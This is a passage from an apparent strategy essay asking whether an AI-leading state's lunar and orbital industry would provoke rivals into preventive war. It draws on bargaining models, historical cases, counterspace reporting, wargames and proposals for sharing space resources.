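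The model also treats each state as one person. Powell shows that a government may prefer war to any deal if victory would help it stay in office. Suppose a government has a 50 percent chance of keeping power in peace and a 90 percent chance after a victory, and whichever domestic side holds power must give the other a fifth of the country's gains. With an even chance of winning the war, the government would reject every possible deal if war destroyed a tenth of what was at stake, but it would accept some deal if war destroyed a fifth.

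Finally, the model allows only peace or all-out war. A real government could also sabotage a factory, arm its allies or spend more on its own industry.

### Would getting richer reassure a rival?

The leading state might argue that its growth harms nobody, and might even share some of the proceeds. But if the two economies started out equal, and the leader's output grew tenfold while its rival's doubled, the rival's people would be twice as rich while their country's share of the combined output fell from a half to a sixth.

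International relations scholars have long argued over whether states care about their own gains or about doing better than others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, reframed the debate by assuming that states want only to be better off themselves. In this model, two states can cooperate in a way that makes both richer, but one may gain more and use its advantage to attack the other. The state that would gain less therefore refuses to cooperate if the losses from fighting are small enough to make war a real option. If those losses are too large, both states cooperate and accept the unequal result.

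Growing richer would reassure a rival only if the leader could not turn its own larger gains into military force. A promise to use those gains peacefully would not be enough, because robot factories could switch to making weapons, and a solar farm that powers hospitals could also power AI systems that design weapons.

Nuclear weapons again make a large difference, because an enormous economic lead does not automatically let one state dominate another that can destroy some of its cities. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the American one, yet the United States has not attacked North Korea since it acquired a bomb. AI might change this by making it possible to find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or to shoot its missiles down. Wealth from space would give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage only if it paid for something like this.

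Some resources are also harder to share than others. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), discussing Powell's work, points out that when China keeps what it holds in a dispute with India, India has less than it wanted, even if goodwill follows. The best lunar ridges are hard to share in the same way. Sunlight, however, is so plentiful that two states could collect it for a long time without getting in each other's way, so a quarrel over it would be about power on Earth.

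### How states have reacted to past shifts in power

Great powers have often had preventive motives for going to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

Fearon concludes that fear of decline made Germany much more willing to risk war in 1914, but did not cause the war by itself. German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing so fast that Germany would soon have to give way to it. Russia could have promised to leave Germany's ally Austria-Hungary alone in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army had grown. Yet German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stay out of the crisis.

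The theory is hard to test statistically because a test requires a measure of what leaders expected, and most data sets record only the power that states had at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They found that the better one state's future chances of winning a war against another, the more likely the other was to start a war against it. This supports the theory, but leaders may not have expected what the model predicts, and a shift in power can make war more likely while leaving it very unlikely.

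A state's growth may be less dangerous when the state chooses it than when it happens without a decision. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment. In their model, a state decides whether to invest, and its rival may attack before the investment pays off. If the rival can see whether the state invests and would attack if it did, the state does not invest, so power does not shift and there is no war.

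Secrecy changes the result, because a state that might escape notice is tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, points out that Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, but would say so whether or not it was true. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to remove weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

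A leading state could hide the purpose of a lunar industry more easily than the industry itself, so disclosing its plans would do more to prevent war than disclosing its equipment. But in the model, disclosure prevents war only because the rival's threat to attack is credible, and a leading state might not believe that a nuclear power would start a war over a lunar factory.

Declining states also have options between doing nothing and going to war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether the rising one is hostile. Limited containment, such as strengthening alliances, reduces what a hostile state gains by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state can then avoid war even during a large shift in power. The model might describe the early years of a space race quite well. It is less reassuring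 about a permanent lead, because a friendly government could later lose power to a hostile one.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapon can change the balance of power between two countries within a few years, so efforts to stop other states from getting one are among the best evidence on how governments respond to a sudden shift in power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. For example, Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor in the 1980s.

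Attacks in peacetime are much rarer. Good Authority, a political science website, counted only two before the recent strikes on Iran: Israel's bombings of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither led to a war. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during 12 days of fighting.

Governments have more often considered an attack and held back. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. They decided against both, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute.

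In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps analysed every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. States were much more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country. The estimated effect of violent conflict was 2.845, almost three times its standard error, and another team reproduced this figure in 2020 using the original data and code. States were also more likely to target very authoritarian governments.

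Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. But Fuhrmann's survey includes cases where such fears seem to have mattered: the United States thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe, and India worried about what other countries would say. The statistics also cover attacks on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while an AI leader would probably have thousands.

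Attackers also consider whether a strike would work. Iraq and Syria had each put most of their effort into one reactor, which Israel could destroy in a single raid, but Iran had spread its programme over several sites. In a 2006 study for the US Army War College, Dan Reiter found that preventive attacks had generally failed to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A rival that expected to delay the leading state by only a year or two would have less reason to risk a war.

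### American restraint and the Soviet bomb

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb and that the American monopoly would end, yet it did not attack.

The United States was less likely to defeat the Soviet Union quickly than its monopoly on atomic bombs suggests. It had 9 bombs in 1946 and about 170 in 1949. A secret American study in May 1949 estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe.

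US intelligence also misjudged the timing. In 1949 it thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in 1953, but they first tested one in August 1949. A government that thinks it has four more years feels less pressure to attack, so this mistake may have helped to keep the peace. A rival could also underestimate how quickly an AI leader would pull ahead.

Some American officials still wanted a preventive war. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested one in 1950, and the government disowned the idea. President Eisenhower considered it in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes. He worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States "to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". If so, Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. By 1954 he was telling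 reporters that preventive war was impossible.

The models above treat deterrence as free, but armies are expensive. Powell uses the letter to describe how a state may also attack because it would rather pay for one war than for an endless arms race. An industrial explosion could strengthen this motive. To keep up with an industry that doubled every year, a rival might have to double its defence spending every year.

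The United States in the 1940s is a closer parallel to an AI leader afraid of losing its lead than to a rival afraid of falling behind. Such a leader could also be tempted by preventive war, especially if rivals were only months away from matching its AI. The American case is encouraging because the United States did not start a preventive war to keep its nuclear monopoly, but it is only one precedent.

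The Soviet Union is the closer comparison for the rival. For four years it faced an enemy that had the atomic bomb, which it lacked, and an economy several times as large. It spied on the American nuclear programme, hurried its own and kept a large army in Europe, but it did not go to war. When it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, it did not shoot down the American and British planes that supplied the city. Stalin had good reasons to wait, since his country had just lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and he could expect to have his own bomb within a few years. A rival with no prospect of catching up would have less reason to wait.

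### Would a rival attack the AI lead itself?

If a rival expected AI to produce an overwhelming industry in space, it might attack before that industry was built. Its earliest target would be the AI project.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival would start by spying on the project and could then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power and cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. The paper argues that this threat could deter states from trying, and it recommends putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

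Their name for the idea recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance of nuclear threats. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the comparison soon after the paper appeared. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until after an attack, but a saboteur has to act earlier, on uncertain evidence, and has to succeed. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise practical problems in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), including how a rival could tell that a project was close to a dangerous threshold. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the same uncertainty could lead to attacks on projects that were nowhere near that threshold.

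The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran soon replaced the machines. Sabotage of this kind might delay an AI leader by some months, which would matter if its lead was only a few months long.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that this advantage, which is the reason for entering the race, would also give other states a reason to stop it by force, because they would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

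They allow that rivals might not go to war if they didn't understand how important the project was, if the leader kept it secret, or if they thought they could win the race themselves. Only the last fits the present well. Governments talk about AI constantly, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is impossible to hide. But as long as Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, China would do better to spend its money on catching up than on a war that could destroy its own data centres too.

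Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on a sudden leap in military power. If AI spread through the economy gradually, they expect other states to keep up well enough to avoid a decisive disadvantage. Industry in space would normally grow slowly, because somebody has to build and launch the first machines. It would become a reason for war only if its doubling time fell to months, or if the AI behind it could already disable a rival's nuclear forces. In the second case, the rival would have a reason to fight whether or not anyone went to space.

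A rival that struck early could have fewer targets to destroy. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, while a mature space industry might have thousands of sites. But the early targets are on the territory of nuclear powers or their partners, people work in them, and the evidence that they will lead to dominance is weakest at that stage. A country with many data centres could also move work between them, as Iran spread its nuclear programme over several sites.

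A rival that is only slightly behind is more likely to spy, steal, sabotage and spend than to start a war on Earth. It might choose war if the gap suddenly grew from months to years, or if it learned that its nuclear weapons would soon stop working as a deterrent. If it waited until self-copying machines were running on the Moon, bombing data centres on Earth might no longer stop the leader, because the machines could carry the AI they needed.

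## How could rivals resist, and would the conflict stay in space?

Rivals can resist a claim in space without going to war by making claims of their own, restricting trade, jamming signals or hacking control centres. They can also attack satellites or launch sites, or set off a nuclear weapon in orbit. States have already used most of the milder methods, but for other reasons, since nobody has yet taken a space resource worth fighting over.

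### Rival claims and coalitions

The mildest response to a claim is to make a similar one. Countries already do this with satellite constellations, racing to file plans with the International Telecommunication Union. In December 2025, Chinese organisations filed for about 200,000 satellites, nearly all of them in two constellations of 96,714 each. A month later, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. By comparison, low Earth orbit held about 16,200 working satellites in July 2026, about two-thirds of them in SpaceX's Starlink, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026).

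Many of the new satellites may never be launched. Phenomenal World describes how states and companies have long filed for "paper satellites" in geostationary orbit, which they had no real plan to build, to block competitors or to sell the rights later. The rules now make this harder for large constellations. An operator has seven years to start, then must launch 10 percent of its satellites within two more years, half within five and all within seven, or lose priority for the rest. To meet the 10 percent requirement, China would need about 19,000 of these satellites in orbit by the end of 2034. At 300 kg each, they would weigh 5,800 tonnes in total, or 27 times the mass China had launched in 2026 by the latest count.

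Governments will next revise the radio rules at a conference in Shanghai in 2027. *Winning the Space Race Will Require a Diplomatic Victory at WRC-27* (Pearl, 2026) warns that the United States cannot take its lead in satellites for granted there.

On the Moon, the rivalry is between the American-led Artemis programme and the International Lunar Research Station, a base that China and Russia plan near the south pole. *Race for Space Law*, an article by the pseudonymous Ari in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the United States builds support through laws and voluntary codes, and China through joint projects. By the time it was written, China had signed more than 170 cooperation agreements on the station with over 50 space agencies and international organisations. Countries can join both groups, as Thailand and Senegal have.

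Both sides also plan nuclear reactors, which could power a base through the two-week lunar night. China and Russia agreed in May 2025 to build one by the mid-2030s. That August, NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, told the agency to have one ready by 2030. He warned that the first country to put a reactor on the Moon might declare a keep-out zone around it and hamper American plans. The reactor's radiation would give its owner a good reason to ask others to stay away.

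In May 2026, researchers at the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air and space power, went further and proposed putting troops on the Moon to prepare for a conflict with China, according to Defense One's *Space Force must prepare for all-out warfare, think tank says* (2026). The Outer Space Treaty bans military bases on the Moon but allows soldiers to do peaceful work there.

Chinese and Russian objections to American policy have sometimes been harsh. As Georgia Tech notes, some Chinese analysts called the safety zones in the Artemis Accords a form of colonisation, and Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, compared them to the American invasion of Iraq. The two countries also objected at the United Nations in April 2026, but the White House still issued its proclamation on the solar system that November.

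China and Russia have also proposed a treaty against weapons in space. According to Ari, the United States rejected it partly because it did not explicitly ban weapons disguised as commercial projects. A rival could similarly object that an AI leader's robot factories might be disguised weapons.

This record does not show that China and Russia would tolerate resource claims in space. Nobody is mining the Moon, so they lose nothing by only protesting. They also plan to build bases and reactors there, and a state that wants to copy a claim has little reason to fight it, as the response to Truman's proclamation showed. Russia has been much less tolerant of satellites that already affect its war in Ukraine.

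### Trade restrictions, jamming and hacking

Rivals could use economic pressure to slow a space industry that still buys its parts on Earth. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in the solar cells of many satellites. It was responding to American controls on computer chips, and it suspended the ban 11 months later during a truce in the trade dispute. A ban like this is better at raising a project's costs than at stopping it, because the leading state has time to find other suppliers.

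Jamming, which drowns out a satellite's signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one, are now common. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers 13 countries developing ways to interfere with space systems, and finds that states have used only non-destructive methods of interference in current wars.

These methods can still do serious damage. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of ground terminals belonging to Viasat, an American satellite internet company. The attack also cut off remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In January 2026, Iran fed false location signals to Starlink terminals and largely shut down the service for Iranians until SpaceX found a fix. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation described the Iranian case in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026),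 a panel discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and cited a count of 161 space-related cyber operations in the Russia-Ukraine war from 2022 to 2025.

Clayton Swope of CSIS told the same panel that states would not have dared to do much of this during the Cold War, when satellites were closely tied to nuclear forces. Since then they have tried one kind of interference after another and found that nobody stopped them. Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi (2025) of the American research organisation CNA point out that jamming is also hard to deter because it is cheap and its effects end when the jammer is switched off.

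An early lunar industry would be easy to disrupt by jamming. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, people on Earth operate the first robots, so a rival could stop the work by blocking the signals. But the rival would have to keep blocking them, and robots that could work unsupervised would carry on. An AI-leading state would therefore be less vulnerable to jamming than anyone else.

### Attacks on satellites

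Russia has moved from jamming satellites to following them. At the CSIS panel in May 2026, Swope said that four of a group of Russian satellites launched in April had moved into the same orbital plane as a radar satellite belonging to ICEYE, a Finnish company that supplies images to Ukraine. Matching another satellite's orbit this closely takes a lot of fuel, so it is unlikely to be an accident. By October another satellite from the group, Cosmos 2612, was moving into position to operate very close to an American-registered commercial satellite that supports Ukraine. Li (2026) suggests in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* that Russia may be counting on a weak Western response if it attacks.

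No state has destroyed another country's satellite. The United States, Russia, China and India have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests. Secure World Foundation says these tests have left 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, 2,773 of them still in orbit. Samson thinks this debris has been a deterrent, because a state that plans to use an orbit has good reason not to fill it with fragments.

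Weapons based in orbit have become more common in 2026. China tested part of one in late October, several months after launching it, according to a Reuters report summarised in *How China's space weapons could threaten America* (Cook, 2026). One of the report's anonymous sources said the complete weapon could attack another satellite. A month before the test, the United States had disclosed its own orbital weapons (Lawrence, 2026, *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat*). American intelligence warns that by the end of the decade China could have energy weapons in orbit that can disable satellites (Altman, 2026, *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites*).

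Pollpeter and colleagues examined ten factors that affect whether the United States can deter Chinese attacks in space. Only the overall military balance and China's growing dependence on its own satellites seemed likely to help. An AI-leading state that crowded its rivals out of orbit would weaken the deterrent effect of satellite dependence, because a state with few satellites has little to lose from the debris an attack creates. The leader might be safer letting rivals acquire valuable property in space than keeping them out.

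### Disruption without control

A rival could make space much less useful to the leading state without controlling it. Swope's CSIS paper, *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, compares low Earth orbit with the strait, which Iran effectively closed during the 2026 war in the Middle East without controlling the sea or the air there. Iran used a little force and threatened more, and the risk and the cost of insurance kept most ships away.

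Nearly 80 percent of working satellites orbit below 800 km, as do 91 percent of those registered in the United States. Many ballistic missiles can reach that height, and about 30 countries had them in 2023. Hitting a satellite also takes precise tracking and guidance, which most of those countries lack, but an attack would not have to be very accurate to frighten investors.

Swope also imagines China or Russia banning missile-carrying satellites from flying over its territory and threatening to shoot down any that did. The ban would have no basis in the Outer Space Treaty. The United States could ignore it, but either side might then have to back down or fire. Space-based interceptors meant to catch Chinese or Russian missiles would have to pass over or near those countries, so the United States could not avoid the confrontation by routing them elsewhere.

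The comparison with Hormuz fits an industry in Earth orbit much better than one on the Moon. Orbital data centres would depend on customers and insurers. Rockets bound for the Moon would face much less danger from debris than satellites do, and higher insurance premiums would not deter a government determined to dominate the solar system. A rival could therefore make the leader's orbital business unprofitable without stopping its robots on the Moon.

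### Launch sites, factories and control centres

Most of an early space industry would be on Earth. Its rockets, chips and first robots would come from a few factories, and operators would control the machines from the ground. *New Rules, New Defenses Could Bring Order to Booming Growth in Orbit* (Roeder, 2026) reports that a panel heard the United States expected a record 206 launches in 2026 from three spaceports, in Florida, California and Virginia. Starship has flown so far from a fourth site, in Texas. John Elbon, interim head of the rocket maker United Launch Alliance, said the launch sites were already stretched and that threats to a launch could begin in the factory.

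The easiest way to stop the industry would therefore be to attack it on Earth. A rival would need a spacecraft to destroy a lunar mine, but many states could use missiles, saboteurs or hackers against the places that supply it. Without those supplies, an early mine would soon run out of spare parts and of components it could not make itself.

Attacks on the ground are also more likely to start a war. Pollpeter and colleagues expect a strike on a launch site to escalate a conflict more than one in orbit because the site is on a country's own territory, and they expect the strongest reaction if people die. Even if the attack is in space, the victim may respond on Earth. Retired Lieutenant General John Shaw told the panel that US Space Command can answer an attack in space with any tool the military has, including bombs and ground troops.

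States at war have already attacked such targets. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar that warns of nuclear missiles, and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. During the 2026 war, American officials said US forces had bombed Iran's space command and achieved space superiority. Samson doubts that they achieved superiority, since Iran could still get satellite pictures from Russia and China. In both cases the countries were already fighting, so neither case shows what would happen if China attacked a launch site in Florida in peacetime.

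### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A nuclear explosion in low orbit would immediately damage satellites in its line of sight with radiation. Charged particles trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would then damage other satellites that passed through them (Secure World Foundation, quoted in Defense One, 2026). In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific, and the radiation eventually disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

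A similar explosion now would do far more harm. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes an American warning that such a weapon could suddenly destroy or damage thousands of satellites belonging to many countries. In November 2026 German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services agreed Russia might put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit before the end of the year. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the claims propaganda, according to *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026), which summarises the investigation. In 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

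Modern satellite networks may make such a weapon more attractive. A network of thousands of satellites can lose a few with little effect, so a state that wanted to disable all of it might see a nuclear explosion as the only reliable method. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, sees destroying American satellites as part of its plan for a nuclear war and a way to keep its nuclear deterrent credible. Swope also worries that Russia has less invested in space than others and might be willing to ruin it for everyone.

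A nuclear explosion in low orbit could destroy the leader's orbital data centres and the satellites its armed forces rely on, but machines on the Moon would survive. They are about a thousand times as far from Earth as satellites in low orbit, and cargo on its way to them would pass fairly quickly through the radiation trapped around Earth. Such an explosion would be a very poor way to stop a lunar industry that no longer needed supplies.

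### When Earth would no longer matter

Until a lunar industry could make everything it needed, which takes about 20 years in the model by Metzger and colleagues, even small imports would give rivals a hold over it. Suppose that the smaller industry in their model, with 156 tonnes of machinery, triples every year but has to import 1 percent of each year's new weight as chips. In year n it needs

0.01 × 312 × 3ⁿ⁻¹ tonnes

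because tripling adds 312 tonnes in the first year and three times as much each year after that. The imports come to about 3 tonnes in the first year, 760 in the sixth and more than 61,000 in the tenth. With four tonnes in Earth orbit for each tonne landed, the tenth year's chips would fill more than 1,600 Starships. An industry that was 99 percent self-sufficient would therefore depend more on Earth's launch sites as it grew.

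The leader could weaken this hold by stockpiling chips. If it landed 1,000 tonnes in advance, using about 27 Starship loads, the industry could keep tripling for almost six years and reach about 100,000 tonnes without another delivery. Rivals would have to act before the stockpile left Earth, and they might not know how large it was.

The table compares what each response could do before and after the industry became self-sufficient.

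| Response | Lunar industry that depends on Earth | Self-sufficient lunar industry |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Delay chips and parts | Almost no effect |
| Jamming and hacking | Interrupt remote control | Little effect if the AI runs on the Moon |
| Attacks on satellites | Break communication links | Make it harder for the owner to give orders |
| Attacks on launch sites and factories | Stop deliveries | Hurt the owner, but not the industry |
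| Nuclear explosion in orbit | Delay deliveries and disrupt communications | Leave the machines intact |

As the industry becomes self-sufficient, a rival could, within a year or two, lose its best chance to stop it. The models of preventive war suggest that such an abrupt loss is more dangerous than a slow decline. A rival would have reason to act before lunar factories could make every essential part, but it would find it hard to tell when that point was near.

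The leading state would still be within range of its rivals' nuclear weapons. Rivals could also attack the ground stations it would need to receive any power or computing that its machines sent back from space.

### What wargames and surveys suggest

The most detailed recent evidence on escalation comes from a two-day workshop that the Mitchell Institute held in January 2026, with about 50 experts from government, industry, universities and allied countries. *Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) describes how four teams, each covering a different region, judged five increasingly serious stages of a hypothetical crisis. Over 180 days, the crisis escalated from a show of force, through jamming and cyberattacks, deaths, and fighting on the ground, to a nuclear explosion in low orbit.

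Deaths brought the crisis to the brink of conflict, but the teams did not treat them as an act of war, even when debris from a Chinese weapons test hit the International Space Station and killed an American astronaut. They did treat an invasion of Taiwan, an attack on a NATO member and physical strikes on the United States as clear red lines. The nuclear explosion seemed less escalatory to them than physical strikes on the United States, even if they knew who was responsible. They also took hostile acts more seriously when rivals coordinated them, so a coalition against an AI leader might appear more threatening than its members acting separately.

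These results suggest that location matters more than the size of the weapon. But the organisers wrote the whole sequence of events in advance, so the workshop shows how experts judged those events, not how two sides would react to each other. By the last stage, the teams had also been through an imagined war, which may have made an explosion with no one nearby seem less shocking. All the teams decided for the United States and its partners, so their judgements are weak evidence of how China would respond to an attack on a Chinese mine.

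Other games have ended badly. Fouillet (2022) describes a French game about managing space traffic in which the players brought their rivalries on Earth into orbit and escalated until debris set off a Kessler-type disaster. In a game by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, reported by SpaceNews, an American commercial satellite goes dead and the U.S. president approves a covert cyberattack on the Chinese satellite suspected of disabling it. China immediately blames the United States. One of the game's findings was that combat in space can lead to combat on Earth.

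Companies would probably own much of an AI leader's equipment in space, but private ownership may not keep a conflict small either. Harvard's Belfer Center ran a simulation of a new confrontation over Ukraine in 2030, with 29 senior players divided into Russian, European, American and commercial teams. Cyber and physical attacks on companies' property proved capable of causing escalation, which challenges the common view that commercial targets are less provocative than government ones.

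Games like these can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely escalation is. Each had few players, and its designers chose a scenario in which something was bound to go wrong.

Surveys reach more people but use simpler questions. In a University of North Dakota study of 173 people, described by New Space Economy, 53 percent said that destroying enough GPS satellites to disable the system would definitely be an act of war. If an adversary destroyed an American intelligence satellite, 59 percent supported destroying at least one foreign satellite in return. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the first result does not establish that most people hold that view.

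In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin used a survey experiment to study cyber and physical attacks in general. They varied the type of attack, the damage, and when and how certainly the victim learned who was responsible. They conclude that covertness affects the risk of escalation more than the weapon or the damage does. If that also holds in space, a rival would run less risk of escalation by secretly causing a lunar power plant to fail than by openly blowing it up. Dust, radiation or faulty software could plausibly explain the failure, at least for a while.

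None of these studies examined a mine or power plant with no crew. The closest comparison is uncrewed satellites, which Pollpeter and colleagues think are harder to protect by deterrence because attacks on them seem less likely to escalate. They add two qualifications relevant to lunar industry. Destroying one satellite in a large network matters little, but destroying something rare and essential could provoke a strong response. Attacking a research satellite with little military value may also provoke a milder reaction than attacking one that armed forces need.

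By that reasoning, the leader might accept the loss of one digging robot but not of its only reactor or chip factory on the Moon. Its reaction would also grow more severe as its plans came to depend on the industry, and by the tenth year it might see even a minor attack as a threat to the country's future.

A rival might therefore face the least risk of war by quietly sabotaging a few uncrewed machines on the Moon while the industry was still small. But it would need spacecraft that could reach the machines, and the leader could replace them. Attacking the leader's launch sites and factories on Earth would do more lasting damage and require no space programme, but it would cross the clearest red line that the experts in the Mitchell workshop recognised.

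## Could a sharing agreement make the claim acceptable?

A rival that attacks a lunar industry, or the launch sites that support it, destroys things both sides might want. An agreement on who gets what would avoid that loss, and space has so many resources that sharing them would require little sacrifice. One-millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so even a tiny share could make a country far richer than any is now.

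In an August 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that a leader in the AI race should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie to an 80 percent chance of the whole pie. In an earlier Forethought paper, he and Moorhouse argue that a state that will probably lose the race should likewise prefer a guaranteed 20 percent to a 20 percent chance of everything.

Both arguments assume that the first part of a fortune is worth more than the last. That is plausible for living standards, since a country needs only so much power for its homes and hospitals, but less so for security. A state with 20 percent of the solar system would have a neighbour with four times as much, and might keep its share only as long as that neighbour allowed it.

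A sharing agreement runs into the commitment problem again. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once one side has superintelligence, it will have no incentive left to share, so the two sides would have to bind themselves before either knows who will win. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly suggests that a state's willingness to sign may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state. The United States is years ahead in launch, so it already has less to gain from a promise to share in that area.

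### What the two sides could agree on

The most direct deal would fix each state's share in advance. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests dividing the solar system's resources evenly among everyone alive today, with portions reserved for future generations. Dividing them by population would give the United States about 4 percent and China and India 17 or 18 percent each. Dividing them by economic output would give the United States about 25 percent, and dividing them by mass launched in 2026 would give it 85 percent. Governments could agree that sharing was fair and still disagree widely about how much each should get.

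With royalties, whoever built the industry would keep it and pay others part of the income. The law of the sea requires similar payments from a state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. The state pays nothing for the first five years, then 1 percent of their value, rising by a percentage point a year to 7 percent. On the same schedule, a space industry that doubled every year would be 32 times as large before it paid anything.

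Investors can plan for a known royalty, as oil companies do. A low rate fixed in advance would therefore mostly answer the objection, in a California Globe review of a book by Rainer Zitelmann, that nobody would risk billions on an asteroid if countries that never built a rocket could sue for a "fair share". The leader's power to stop paying is a more serious weakness of a sharing agreement.

States could also reserve sites for latecomers. Under the original seabed rules, a company from a rich country that wanted to mine had to propose two areas of equal estimated value, and the International Seabed Authority kept one for developing countries. Because the company might be left with either area, it had no reason to offer a bad one. The same method could work for lunar ridges. Christine Tiballi's work on "Designated Lunar Areas", which Open Lunar's *Fellowship Topic Areas 2026* invites researchers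 to build on, may help governments choose the sites. But a reserved ridge would only give a latecomer somewhere to start. If industry doubled every year, a state that arrived seven years late with the same equipment would have 1/128 as much industry as the leader.

A temporary ban on large-scale use would postpone the question. MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize space resources would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion, leaving a leading state with only the energy available on Earth. He recommends making such commitments explicitly temporary and cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members joined under interim terms, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than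 the United States to join.

Intelsat's members wanted a working network throughout those nine years, but states under a mining ban might spend the time preparing for the ban to end.

States may find it easier to agree on questions about the far future. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments care so little about gains in the far future that they might give them up to show goodwill. Forethought's list of projects includes a moratorium on travel to other stars, perhaps until 2100. However, if states make a promise because it requires no sacrifice anytime soon, they may abandon it once they can reach the resources.

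### Rules that start later

"If–then" rules are meant to use this lack of interest. States would agree on limits now, but the limits would apply only after a trigger. MacAskill's examples of triggers are the start of an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress once AI improves AI, and a space economy that has reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

The 1 percent trigger would be roughly $1.2 trillion a year. The space industry is already worth a few hundred billion dollars, mostly from satellites that serve people on Earth, and 80,000 Hours cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040. Satellite internet and navigation could therefore trigger the rule before anyone had mined anything. A lunar industry that made machines only for itself might never trigger it, because it would have no sales. The tonnage of machinery made off Earth would be a better measure.

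The limits would also have to be ready to apply at once, since a trigger that only started negotiations could come too late. If Earth's economy stood still, a space economy 1 percent the size of Earth's would match it in fewer than seven doublings. Governments would have nearly seven years if the space economy doubled annually, and about seven months if it doubled monthly.

The start of an intelligence explosion is harder to measure from outside. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest defining it as the point when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labour. The leading company or state would know this first and would have the most reason to deny it.

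### The US–China bargain

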